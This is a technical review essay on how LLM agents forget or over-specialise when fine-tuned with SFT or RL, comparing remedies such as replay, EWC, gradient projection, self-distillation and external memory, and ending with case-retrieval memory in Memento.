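Over-specialisation shows up only when an agent has to use its new skill under changed conditions. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and another with RL on 6,050 invented tool-use tasks, mostly looking up places and doing calculations, until both were nearly perfect. They then changed the environment by renaming tools or giving them random names, making tools return errors, and rewriting one tool's description so that the tool multiplied by 0.1 instead of 0.5. Both agents got worse. The SFT agent tended to reuse memorised tool names and call sequences. The RL agent relied more on the descriptions but was poor at recognising requests it could not fulfil, which Lv and colleagues attribute to a reward that favours reaching an answer.

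*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied transfer and forgetting on a larger scale. It used GRPO to train 3- and 7-billion-parameter models in five text environments: WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a game), ALFWorld (household tasks) and BabyAI (moving around a grid).

Within one environment, the skill carried over well to harder tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model initially succeeded on 17.4 per cent of WebShop's harder tasks. After training only on the easier ones, it scored 77.5 per cent, close to the 81.4 it reached by training on the hard ones. The gain was smaller on SearchQA, where training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones from 10.4 to 21.1, compared with 27.0 after training on hard ones. In most cases, the best order was easy tasks first, then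 hard ones.

Much less carried over to other environments. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's scores after training in a single environment:

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
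| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in unfamiliar ones. Of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments, 15 rose and 5 fell. The largest gain came from training on SearchQA and testing on WebShop. The base model pasted the customer's whole request into the search box, while the trained model had learned to search for the important details. The largest loss came from training on BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues found that the agent had learned to rely on this list, and its score on WebShop, which has no such list, fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

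They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs, and report little forgetting. Their scores support this: after training on the second environment, the score on the first fell by an average of 2.0 points (a backward transfer of −2.0). The largest drop was on TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the model ended with a lower score on the second environment than a model trained only there, so their claim that it learns the second environment as well as it would alone, or better, is too generous. On BabyAI, for example, the model trained on ALFWorld first scored 75.6, while the model trained only on BabyAI scored 88.8.

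Some of the largest losses were on environments outside the two used for training, which backward transfer does not measure. A model trained on ALFWorld scored 72.9 on BabyAI, but further training on WebShop lowered that to 49.7, below the base model's 67.0. A model trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 on WebShop, but further training on BabyAI lowered that to 23.0, also below the base model. When Xi and colleagues trained on all five environments in turn, the final scores were comparable to those from training on a mixture, though there was more forgetting on ALFWorld and SearchQA along the way. All their tests were agent tasks, so they did not measure general knowledge or instruction-following.

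A study at Meta, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging about transfer. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RL in one of four environments at a time. In preliminary experiments, scores in the other environments dropped as the score in the training environment rose. The base model was different from Xi and colleagues'. For the main experiments, Liu and colleagues also first gave the model some practice in environments where it had almost never succeeded, so it may have had more ability to lose. When this practice was SFT, it protected the agent's performance in the environments it covered during later RL, but made the agent worse in those it left out. Letting the agent reason step by step during RL helped to preserve its performance in other environments, even when it did not improve performance in the training environment.

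A model trained with RL can also lose solutions to the kind of task it was trained on. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO in five domains, with copies saved during training. The final copy solved 2,808 tasks, but at least three copies had solved each of 4,553 tasks. A backward-transfer score calculated from the final averages would miss this loss, because new successes offset the lost ones. Some of the gap may be chance rather than forgetting. If every copy had a one-in-three chance of solving a given task, at least three of them would quite likely solve it, but the last one would probably fail.

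### What predicts a large loss

Goedel-Prover and the milder cases differ in base model, subject and tests as well as in the amount of training data, so comparing them cannot show how much the amount of data matters. The clearest controlled comparison is between training methods. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data and measured the change on 28 general benchmarks. SFT lowered scores by 12.7 per cent on average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered them by less than 3 per cent, and the gap remained when the researchers matched the training conditions. SFT did fairly little damage to the models' ability to choose and call tools, but their ability to keep track of a conversation over several turns, which agents need just as much, fell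 by 16.6 per cent in the Llama models and 10.2 per cent in the Gemma models.

The evidence on SFT and RL is less consistent. Thede and colleagues also tried GRPO on medium-sized models and found that average forgetting was about as low as with DPO, although some models lost more of their ability to follow instructions and formats. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examined almost 30 combinations of model and training, and found the effects of SFT and RL on reasoning so similar that it did not separate them. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent will forget less with RL than with SFT.

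Harmon and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models forgot little when they trained on small reasoning datasets. Results with large datasets were mixed, and no single factor explained them. Small datasets can still do harm, since 7,000 ToolACE samples were enough to ruin multi-turn tool use in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal mixture with an equal amount of general instruction data, some abilities held up better and others worse, with no consistent advantage for either. This casts doubt on many developers' assumption that training on a narrow subject causes the damage and that mixing in general data prevents it. Too little variety in the form of the examples looks more dangerous than a narrow subject. ToolACE had few long conversations, the Lean traces had no cases where the agent should leave its tools alone, and the nutrition data had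 only questions about food. Each model did badly at what its examples had left out. This is only a pattern across unrelated studies, because none of them varied the form of the examples while holding everything else fixed.

Studies disagree about whether larger models forget more. An early and much-cited paper by Yun Luo and co-authors, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2023), found that forgetting got worse as models grew, with a drop of about 10 per cent on MMLU, according to Harmon and colleagues' summary. Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting with widely used training methods, and generally less in larger models. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation with size. The largest model in these studies has 80 billion parameters, so the findings may not hold for the biggest models now in use.

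The choice of test can hide a loss or exaggerate it. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher than before on MMLU-Pro and IFEval, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4 per cent. Even a single benchmark's average can conceal changes, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same score. Harmon and colleagues therefore count the individual questions that go from right to wrong, and subtract the number they would expect from guessing. For a test with k options they estimate that number as:

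flips expected from chance = [(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after)

If a model scores 60 per cent on a four-option test both before and after training, guessing alone would be expected to turn (0.4 / 3) × 0.4, or about 5 per cent, of all answers from right to wrong. If 12 per cent actually went from right to wrong, the model would have forgotten about 7 per cent of the material, even though its average score had not changed.

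Liu and colleagues found that an environment's apparent resemblance to the training environment is a poor guide to how well a fine-tuned agent keeps its performance there. ALFWorld's household tasks look much like those in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory where the agent also handles objects in different rooms. Yet agents trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, did better in SciWorld than agents trained on ALFWorld. Across the four environments, transfer was better when each observation contained more information and when the tasks needed more planning. Four environments are very few for a correlation, but Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant details to the observations during training without changing the tasks. The agents then did better in environments they had never seen.

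## Can weights be updated with less damage?

Most of the models that lost general ability were trained only on data for the new task, so nothing in the training objective protected their existing abilities. Developers can help protect those abilities by limiting how the weights change, mixing in older data, training the model on text it wrote itself, or putting the new knowledge into separate parts of the model. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on question answering and single tool calls, and seldom on agents that act over many turns.

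### Limits on the update

LoRA trains less than one per cent as many parameters as full fine-tuning, but its updates can still push the model in a direction that matters to old tasks. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) shows that the disturbance to old inputs depends on how large the update is and how closely its directions line up with those inputs. It does not depend on the number of directions, which is what LoRA restricts.

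*MemSFT* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2024 in which LoRA still caused systematic forgetting, and models that gained more on the target task lost more elsewhere. The team also trained Qwen3 models on biology tasks full of DNA and protein sequences, and measured general ability as the average score on five benchmarks. In the 32-billion-parameter model, LoRA lowered the average by 3.7 points and full SFT lowered it by 25.6. In the 14-billion model, the losses were 9.6 and 31.4 points. But in the 8-billion model, LoRA did more harm than full SFT, with a loss of 17.1 points against 13.5, and it also taught the model less biology.

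LoRA also did worse than SFT in a test on Chinese law, even though LoRA made one pass through the data and SFT made three. The LoRA model's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 96.4 to 51.8, while its scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests rose slightly. The model may have learned from the legal examples to answer briefly and stopped working through problems. A loss of knowledge would have lowered the knowledge scores too.

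A more selective approach is to penalise changes to the weights that matter most. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in 2017. It trains on

new-task loss + (λ/2) × Σ F_k (θ_k − θ*_k)²

where θ*_k is the value of weight k before the new training and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_k, the Fisher information, is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the model's outputs with respect to weight k. It is large when a small change to that weight alters the outputs a lot.

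Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a penalty of the same form by expanding the change in old-task behaviour around the old weights, so it too is a curvature approximation that is reliable only near those weights. *CFA* (2026) reports what can happen further away, when EWC is combined with an RL method on models that read images as well as text. On one medical task, the combination worked well for a 2-billion-parameter model, but when a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on the same task, its score on a document-reading benchmark fell from 64.4 to 3.8.

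Luo, Wang and colleagues replace the Fisher information with a measure that takes less compute. Their method, CPO, finds the weights that changed most during earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them. After a 4-billion-parameter model had learned five visual reasoning tasks in turn, its average score was 67.3 with CPO and 55.9 with the same RL method without the penalty. Protecting an equally large random set of weights gave only 56.2, so the choice of weights matters. With CPO, the average on general benchmarks rose from the base model's 59.5 to 64.3, though the score on one test of everyday photographs fell from 68.2 to 49.4. CPO protected general ability less well in *CFA*'s tests, where a 2-billion-parameter model trained with it on a navigation task lost 23 per cent of its score on the worst-affected benchmark.

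### Why a constrained update can still cause forgetting

Gradient projection sets a stricter limit. Before each step, it computes the gradient of the loss on some old examples and removes whatever part of the update would, to a first approximation, raise that loss. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Mistral 7B, using a form of LoRA to train the model to label the sentiment of sentences with codes. Before this training, the model answered a set of 23 old prompts correctly. After ordinary SFT, it still answered 5 per cent of them correctly. In a study of Mistral and a second model, all 8,192 projected updates satisfied the constraint, but Mistral still kept only about 4 per cent of its correct answers.

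Ma and colleagues explain this by splitting the change in old loss at each step into four terms:

h'u + (q − h)'u + (g − q)'u + r

Here u is the update, h is the stored gradient for the sample of old examples, q is the current gradient for the same sample, and g is the current gradient for everything the developer wants to protect. The remainder r comes from curvature. Projection ensures that h'u is not positive, but it does not correct for a stale stored gradient, a sample that represents the old behaviour badly, or curvature.

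A model with two weights, a and b, shows the problem. Suppose the old loss is ½(a² + b²) and the model starts at a = 1, b = 0, where the loss is 0.5. The gradient there points along a, so a step of 0.1 along b passes the test. If the program keeps using that stored gradient, ten such steps all pass and take the model to a = 1, b = 1, where the old loss has doubled to 1.

The constraint's effect also depended heavily on where it was applied. Most training uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient using a running record of earlier ones. Mistral kept 98 per cent of its old answers when Ma and colleagues applied one combined constraint to the gradient before Adam processed it, but only 7 per cent when they applied it to the final update. Their decomposition does not predict this result, and it is surprising because the final update is what changes the weights.

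Even the better version kept only 55 per cent on two further sets of 60 old prompts, where the answer had to match exactly and stop in the right place. On the original prompts, the model had fallen to 30 per cent after 16 of the 128 updates before recovering, a drop that a test at the end of training would miss.

### Replaying old data

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, which adds the loss on those examples to the objective. If g_old and g_new are the gradients of the old and new losses, η is the learning rate and replay has weight λ, the step becomes −η(g_new + λg_old). To a first approximation, the replay part lowers the old loss by ηλ‖g_old‖². Unlike a stored constraint, replay responds to damage during training, because g_old grows when the old loss starts to climb steeply, which makes the correction larger.

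In the sentiment experiment, Ma and colleagues tested replay by adding 228 presentations of old examples to 2,048 new ones. Mistral kept 98 per cent of its answers to the original old prompts and 74 per cent on the stricter sets, compared with 4 per cent on the stricter sets after ordinary SFT. Accuracy on the new task was 93.8 per cent with replay and 92.4 per cent without it, so replay did not reduce new learning. On the stricter sets, the model trained with replay put the new codes into 23 of 960 answers to unrelated questions, compared with 886 for the model trained without it.

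OPLoRA keeps updates away from the most important directions in the original weights, while CLoRA penalises LoRA updates that enter certain fixed directions. In another experiment, one model was trained on news classification, then sentiment classification, then extracting information into a structured format. The table shows accuracy on each task, in per cent, just after the model had learned that task and after it had learned all three.

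| Protection | News | Sentiment | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 → 55.5 | 95.3 → 78.1 | −21.9 |
| EWC | 82.0 → 53.9 | 93.8 → 78.1 | −21.9 |
| CLoRA | 82.8 → 50.0 | 93.8 → 91.4 | −17.6 |
| OPLoRA | 85.9 → 74.2 | 93.0 → 70.3 | −17.2 |
| Gradient projection | 82.0 → 68.8 | 95.3 → 77.3 | −15.6 |
| Replay (10 per cent) | 82.0 → 81.3 | 93.8 → 92.2 | −1.2 |

Every method reached at least 98 per cent on the third task. OPLoRA kept its protected directions intact almost to the limit of numerical precision, but those directions came from the original weights, before the model learned news and sentiment. Ma and colleagues ran each method only twice, so the differences among the middle rows mean little, but the gap between replay and the other methods is much larger.

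Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, can preserve most of a model's original answers even in small amounts. Mistral kept 84 per cent of its original answers when old examples made up 2 per cent of the data, and 97 per cent when they made up 5 per cent. Saving all the old examples for the end of training gave nearly the same final score as spreading them out, but loss on the old data rose until then. When the new task was information extraction, replay lowered the share of exact answers on the two stricter sets from 98 to 75 per cent, though in one of those sets nearly all the affected answers still had the right content in the wrong form.

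All of this requires the old data, which few developers have for a general-purpose model, so they substitute other general examples. Wang and colleagues mixed their biology data with an equal amount of general instruction data while training a LoRA, which reduced the forgetting but did not remove it. Thede and colleagues also had mixed results with general data. In RL, a developer can save the model's own successful attempts and replay them. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), this helped models stay able to solve a wider range of problems at least once in 128 tries.

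### RL's Razor

Data is on-policy when the current version of the model wrote it. RL works this way, since the model trains on its own attempts, while SFT usually relies on text from people or another model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy training keeps a model close to its starting point, and that this closeness determines how much it forgets. They measure it with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over possible replies,

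KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(reply) × log [p(reply) / q(reply)]

The divergence is zero if p and q are identical, and it grows when q gives little probability to replies that p favours.

Suppose the base model responds to a customer pleading for a refund by refusing and offering a rebooking with probability 0.60, refusing and quoting the policy with probability 0.10, and wrongly paying the refund with probability 0.30. RL rewards both kinds of refusal, but it mostly strengthens the first because the model produces it far more often. The probabilities might end at 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01. If the airline's SFT transcripts all quote the policy, they might instead end at 0.14, 0.85 and 0.01. Both agents handle 99 per cent of cases correctly, but KL(base ‖ new) is 0.78 after RL and 1.68 after SFT, so SFT has moved the model further than the task required.

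*RL's Razor* proves that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct solution nearest the starting point. But the proof measures divergence in the opposite direction, KL(new ‖ base), and assumes a simpler family of models than neural networks, so the main evidence comes from the experiments.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool calls, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They ran SFT and RL with dozens of settings to compare models with equal scores on the new task. With RL, scores on older benchmarks hardly changed, while with SFT they fell as the new skill improved. KL divergence on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment, and 71 per cent for the language models. In the image experiment, the size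 of the weight change explained at most 58 per cent, even when weighted by Fisher information. This may partly explain why EWC disappoints.

Two of the study's checks separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. In the image experiment, SFT caused less forgetting than RL when it used the correct labels calculated to keep the model closest to its starting point. A version of RL that learns only from successful attempts behaved like the full version, so RL's advantage does not depend on penalising failures.

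In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. SFT on correct answers that the initial model had written still caused considerable forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, and takes less compute than generating them at every step. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit of RL with supervised training.

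Many RL methods also include an explicit penalty for diverging from the base model. The experiments in *RL's Razor* had no such penalty, and Luo, Wang and colleagues confuse the paper's claim with the effect of the penalty when they describe it. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty usually made little difference to forgetting, and *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same result.

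The most direct challenge comes from models that learn several difficult tasks in a row. In Luo, Wang and colleagues' sequence of five visual tasks, GRPO averaged 59.3 when each task was tested just after it was learned, but 48.5 across all five at the end. With SFT, the average fell from 62.8 to 40.3. On general benchmarks, the base model's average fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with SFT. RL did less damage than SFT, but the damage was still substantial. *CFA* reports a worse case, in which GRPO training on navigation lowered a model's score on one benchmark by 40.5 per cent.

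Luo, Wang and colleagues also explain why the proposed law might fail. What matters for an old task is how much the model's behaviour changes on that task's prompts, and the change on new prompts is a good substitute only when the two kinds of prompt are similar. They prove that the loss in average reward on an old task is at most

B × √(H/2 × KL_old)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of a reply in tokens, and KL_old is the average divergence per token on old prompts. This is a loose guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1 and replies of up to 1,000 tokens, it rules out a total loss only if KL_old is below 0.002. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* also treats KL divergence as an incomplete predictor. A developer can reasonably use divergence on the new task as a cheap warning sign, but a low value does not show that a distant ability has survived.

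### A model that teaches itself

RL needs a reward, and many developers have only demonstrations. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turns demonstrations into on-policy training. It uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the request x and writes a reply. The teacher sees the same request together with a demonstration c of a good response, and assigns probabilities to each token of the student's reply. Training then moves the student towards the teacher by reducing

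L(θ) = KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c))

The student learns to write what it would have written after reading a demonstration, rather than to copy the demonstration. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, because a frozen teacher held back learning and an exact copy of the student made training unstable. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues got the best results with the divergence reversed, although the version above fits their theory better.

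The method relies on the teacher being competent and close to the base model. The teacher is the base model with a suitable demonstration in its context. On a tool-use dataset, the base model chose the right call 42 per cent of the time without a demonstration, while the teacher did so every time. The teacher's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations.

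The next table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after training on one skill. The first number in each cell is the score on the new skill and the second is the average score on six general benchmarks, which was 65.5 for the base model. "SFT with repair" means SFT followed by on-policy training that pulls the model back towards the base model on general prompts.

| Skill (base model's score) | SFT | SFT with repair | SDFT |
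|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (32.1) | 66.2 / 53.4 | 66.0 / 60.2 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Tool use (42.9) | 63.2 / 56.0 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medicine (30.1) | 35.5 / 60.2 | 35.6 / 62.6 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT did better than SFT on both measures for every skill. Science training with SDFT still lowered the instruction-following score from 74.3 to 66.8, but SFT lowered it to 35.3. When one model learned the three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier ones with SDFT, but with SFT it lost each skill soon after starting the next. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues present this last result only as curves on a normalised scale, so the exact losses are unclear.

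*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests SDFT independently on a newer model and a different training sequence (tool use, finance and biology). Of the eight methods compared, SDFT was the only one to finish with all three scores at or above the base model's. The test used a modified version of SDFT in which the model from the previous stage acts as the teacher. Methods of this kind were also slow to replace outdated facts, as one would expect from training that pulls a model towards its earlier version.

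SDFT can also teach facts. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89 per cent of questions fully correctly, compared with 80 per cent for SFT. On questions that needed the facts only indirectly, it scored 98 per cent, compared with 80 for SFT. This suggests that SDFT reduces over-specialisation as well as forgetting. The same base model with the correct article in its context scored 91 per cent on the first set of questions and 100 on the second, so SDFT nearly matched retrieval that always fetches the right document.

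The method needs a model that learns well from examples in its context, and at 3 billion parameters it did worse than SFT on the science questions. It works poorly for large changes in style, such as teaching a model to reason step by step when it doesn't already do so. Student models sometimes pick up phrases like "Based on the text", which make sense only for the teacher. Training also takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long.

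### New knowledge in separate parts

Some models contain a large table of trained values, called memory slots, and read only a few of them for each input. In 2025, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues proposed sparse memory fine-tuning, which trains only the slots that the model reads for the new material. According to Wu, they argue that this causes less forgetting than LoRA or full fine-tuning.

Wu tested a related idea on a version of Qwen3.8 with 125 billion parameters and an added n-gram memory, a table indexed by pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens. If training changes only table entries, an input that reads none of the changed entries produces exactly the same output as before. Wu trained three copies of the model to inflect words in seven languages, one language after another. Training changed only the table in the first copy, used a single LoRA throughout in the second, and in the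 third used a new LoRA for each language, which was merged into the weights.

| | Before training | N-gram table | One LoRA | Merged LoRAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in internal representation of mathematics problems | – | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Mathematics problems solved, of 128 | 71 | 68 | 32 | 94 |
| Coding problems solved, of 64 | 51 | 55 | 52 | 55 |
| Final accuracy on the language tasks | – | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |

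The table disturbed the model's general representations least, and the disturbance stopped growing after the first language. But the model learned difficult material poorly with the table. Just after training on Northern Sami, it got 13 of 64 test words right with the table and about 32 with either LoRA. Training on later languages also rewrote table entries that earlier languages needed. Measured by the loss on correct answers, the model forgot learned languages as much with the table as with the single LoRA, and about twice as much as with the merged LoRAs.

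Wu concludes that new knowledge should go only into the table, since drift that keeps growing must eventually damage the base model. The behavioural results don't yet support that. The merged LoRAs learned more than the table did, and they lost only one of the mathematics problems that the original model had solved, while the table lost ten. Many of the differences in mathematics reflect whether a program could read the final answer, and the experiment had only one run and one order of languages. Seven tasks may also be too few for the predicted damage to appear.

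MemSFT moves the new knowledge out of the main model altogether. Wang and colleagues first build an index of every position in the domain's example answers, recording which token came next. For any new context, similar positions in the index suggest a distribution over next tokens. They train a second model, the memory, to reproduce those suggestions along with the correct answers. The main model stays frozen, and a small network called a router mixes the two models' predictions for each token:

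p(token) = (1 − λ_t) × p_main(token) + λ_t × p_memory(token)

The router sets λ_t separately at each step. In one geoscience answer, it gave the memory an average weight of 0.99 for the numbers in the result and 0.20 for connecting words.

Each cell below gives the domain score, then the general average.

| Model and domain | Base | SFT | LoRA | MemSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, biology | 5.1 / 80.6 | 37.3 / 67.0 | 32.1 / 63.5 | 42.8 / 81.2 |
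| Qwen3-14B, biology | 6.6 / 83.2 | 41.2 / 51.8 | 32.1 / 73.6 | 42.9 / 83.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, biology | 6.3 / 85.4 | 43.8 / 59.8 | 41.4 / 81.7 | 42.8 / 85.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, law | 49.8 / 83.2 | 55.0 / 73.0 | 56.5 / 69.7 | 56.5 / 83.8 |

MemSFT matched or beat every alternative in the domain except SFT on the largest model, and general ability barely changed. (The LoRA biology scores for the two smaller models agree to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.) The same 8-billion-parameter memory also raised a 235-billion-parameter model's biology score from 1.1 to 42.1. Searching the biology examples and pasting up to 50 of them into the 14-billion-parameter model's context raised its score only to 12.2, so for unfamiliar material of this kind, stored text was a poor replacement for training.

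The router, rather than the freezing of the main model, preserved general ability in use. When a fixed λ of 0.7 replaced the router, the 14-billion-parameter model's general average fell to 44.3, lower than after SFT, although none of its own weights had changed. The router was trained on a mixture of domain and general examples, which makes the method similar to replay. Routing was also fairly easy here, because DNA sequences look nothing like the general tests. A refund agent would need airline knowledge and general reasoning in the same sentence, and these experiments provide little evidence of how well a router handles that.

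### What remains of the case against fine-tuning

Weight updates erode other abilities mainly when fine-tuning is naive, meaning SFT on text from another source, with no old data and no tests of general ability during training. A 7-billion-parameter model can learn a skill through SDFT and lose a point or less of general ability on average, and adding a few per cent of old examples can preserve most of what ordinary SFT destroys. Critics overstate their case when they treat the losses from naive SFT as unavoidable in any weight update.

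Weight updates come with no guarantee that the model will keep its earlier abilities. EWC was among the better methods for one model but ruined a larger one from the same family. Gradient projection satisfied its constraint at every step, but the model still lost its old answers. A developer has to test the model after each update, and can test only a sample of what it could do before.

There is less evidence on over-specialisation, because most of these studies measure what a model lost, and few test whether its new skill works with unfamiliar tools or in a different environment. SDFT's success with indirect questions is encouraging, but it concerns facts rather than actions. The objection that fine-tuning is expensive mostly still holds, because several remedies add computation or require old data, although MemSFT can save training by sharing one memory among several models.

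Some of the difficulty also remains when knowledge is stored outside the main model's weights. Wu's n-gram table left those weights unchanged, but the languages stored in it still overwrote one another.

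## How does an agent learn while its weights stay fixed?

An agent with fixed weights learns by saving information after one task and reading it before another. LLM agents have worked this way since at least 2023. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) lists some early systems. In Reflexion, an agent writes reflections on its own attempts and stores them. Voyager builds a library of skills for a video game character, and MemGPT moves text between the context and a larger store, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 218 papers on memory in LLM agents from 2023 to 2025 and found that publication accelerated sharply in 2025.

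### Memento: retrieving past cases

Memento (Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) uses case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar one. One language model, the planner, breaks the task into subtasks, and another, the executor, carries them out with tools such as a search engine, a web crawler and a Python interpreter. Only the planner reads past cases. Each case records a task, the agent's plan and whether the agent succeeded.

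Suppose a customer asks the refund agent to refund a basic economy ticket three days after booking it. Memento first retrieves cases that may help. The planner reuses them by reading them alongside the new request and writing a plan. When the conversation ends, the system evaluates the result, giving a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It then retains the new task, plan and reward as another case. It keeps failures as well as successes so the planner can avoid plans like those that failed.

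Zhou and colleagues write the agent's behaviour as a sum over the cases in the case bank M:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p_LLM(a | s, c)

Here s is the situation, a is an action, μ is the probability of retrieving case c, and p_LLM is the probability that the language model takes action a after reading that case. Fine-tuning would change p_LLM, whereas Memento keeps it fixed, adds cases to the memory M, and changes μ by learning which cases to retrieve.

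To learn μ, the system needs a value for each case. Q(s, c) is the reward it can expect if it shows the model case c in situation s. Always showing the case with the highest Q would leave the others untried, so Zhou and colleagues add a bonus for variety, equal to α times the entropy of μ (a measure of how evenly the choices are spread). The best retrieval policy is then a softmax:

μ(c | s, M) = exp(Q(s, c) / α) / Σ exp(Q(s, c′) / α), with the sum over all cases c′

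The next table applies this to three invented cases. Since the reward is 1 or 0 and the request needs only one plan, Q is the chance that the model handles the customer correctly after reading the case.

| Case shown to the model | Q | Retrieved at α = 0.2 | Retrieved at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic economy ticket, correctly refused after a date check | 0.9 | 87% | 47% |
| Basic economy ticket, refused without a date check | 0.5 | 12% | 32% |
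| Flexible ticket, correctly refunded | 0.1 | 2% | 21% |

Using the same language model throughout, the agent handles the customer correctly 84 per cent of the time when α is 0.2, 60 per cent when α is 1, and 50 per cent when cases are picked at random.

When a task takes several steps, Q also has to include the value of the situation that the agent reaches next. In this framework that value is

α log Σ exp(Q / α)

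For the three cases at α = 0.2, the total is 0.93, with 0.84 from expected reward and 0.09 from a variety bonus. The update rule printed in the paper omits the division by α inside the exponential and would give 0.33, less than the agent would get by picking cases at random. This omission should not affect the paper's results, because the experiments use a simplified version in which the planner acts once and Q depends only on the immediate reward.

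Memento comes with two retrievers, and only one of them learns. The similarity-based retriever uses a fixed text encoder to turn each task into a list of numbers, and picks the cases whose lists are closest to that of the new task. The trained retriever is a small neural network that reads the situation and a case and estimates Q, the probability of success. After each task it adjusts its weights to reduce

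−r log Q − (1 − r) log(1 − Q)

where r is the reward. The two can disagree about the refund agent's customer, who may plead in almost the same words as someone who held a flexible ticket and deserved a refund. A similarity-based retriever would tend to show the planner that misleading case. A trained one can learn that showing it in such situations leads to mistakes.

In practice, both retrievers take the few highest-ranked cases, so the value of α doesn't affect which cases are chosen. The planner reads these cases together, so the sum over single cases only approximates what the agent does. Zhou and colleagues got the best results with four cases. Showing the planner 32 gave slightly worse results and used more compute.

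### How much the cases add

Memento's best-known result is on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and other tools. It scored 87.88 per cent on the validation set with three attempts at each question, and 70.91 per cent with the same two models and a single attempt. The three attempts were not independent, because the case bank kept records of earlier attempts at the same questions. On the separate test set, Memento used only the cases it had gathered during validation and scored 79.40 per cent. Zhou and colleagues do not report a GAIA score without cases, so it is unclear how much of either result comes from memory.

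*Memento* also claims that its agent outperforms the best training-based system. The comparison uses seven question-answering datasets assembled for *DeepResearcher* (2025), which trained an agent with RL to search the live web. Memento's answers scored 80.4 under a GPT-4o-mini judge, and DeepResearcher's scored 60.5. But DeepResearcher is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other trained rivals are also 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Memento ran on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, far more capable commercial models from OpenAI, so the size of the gap is very weak evidence about how memory compares with training.

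Removing parts of Memento shows this. These are its scores under the same judge, with the seven datasets in the last column. Humanity's Last Exam has very difficult academic questions, and SimpleQA has short factual ones.

| System | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | Seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone, with no tools | 8.7 | 21.5 | 62.8 |
| Memento without cases | 17.4 | 89.7 | 72.2 |
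| Memento with cases | 24.4 | 95.0 | 80.4 |

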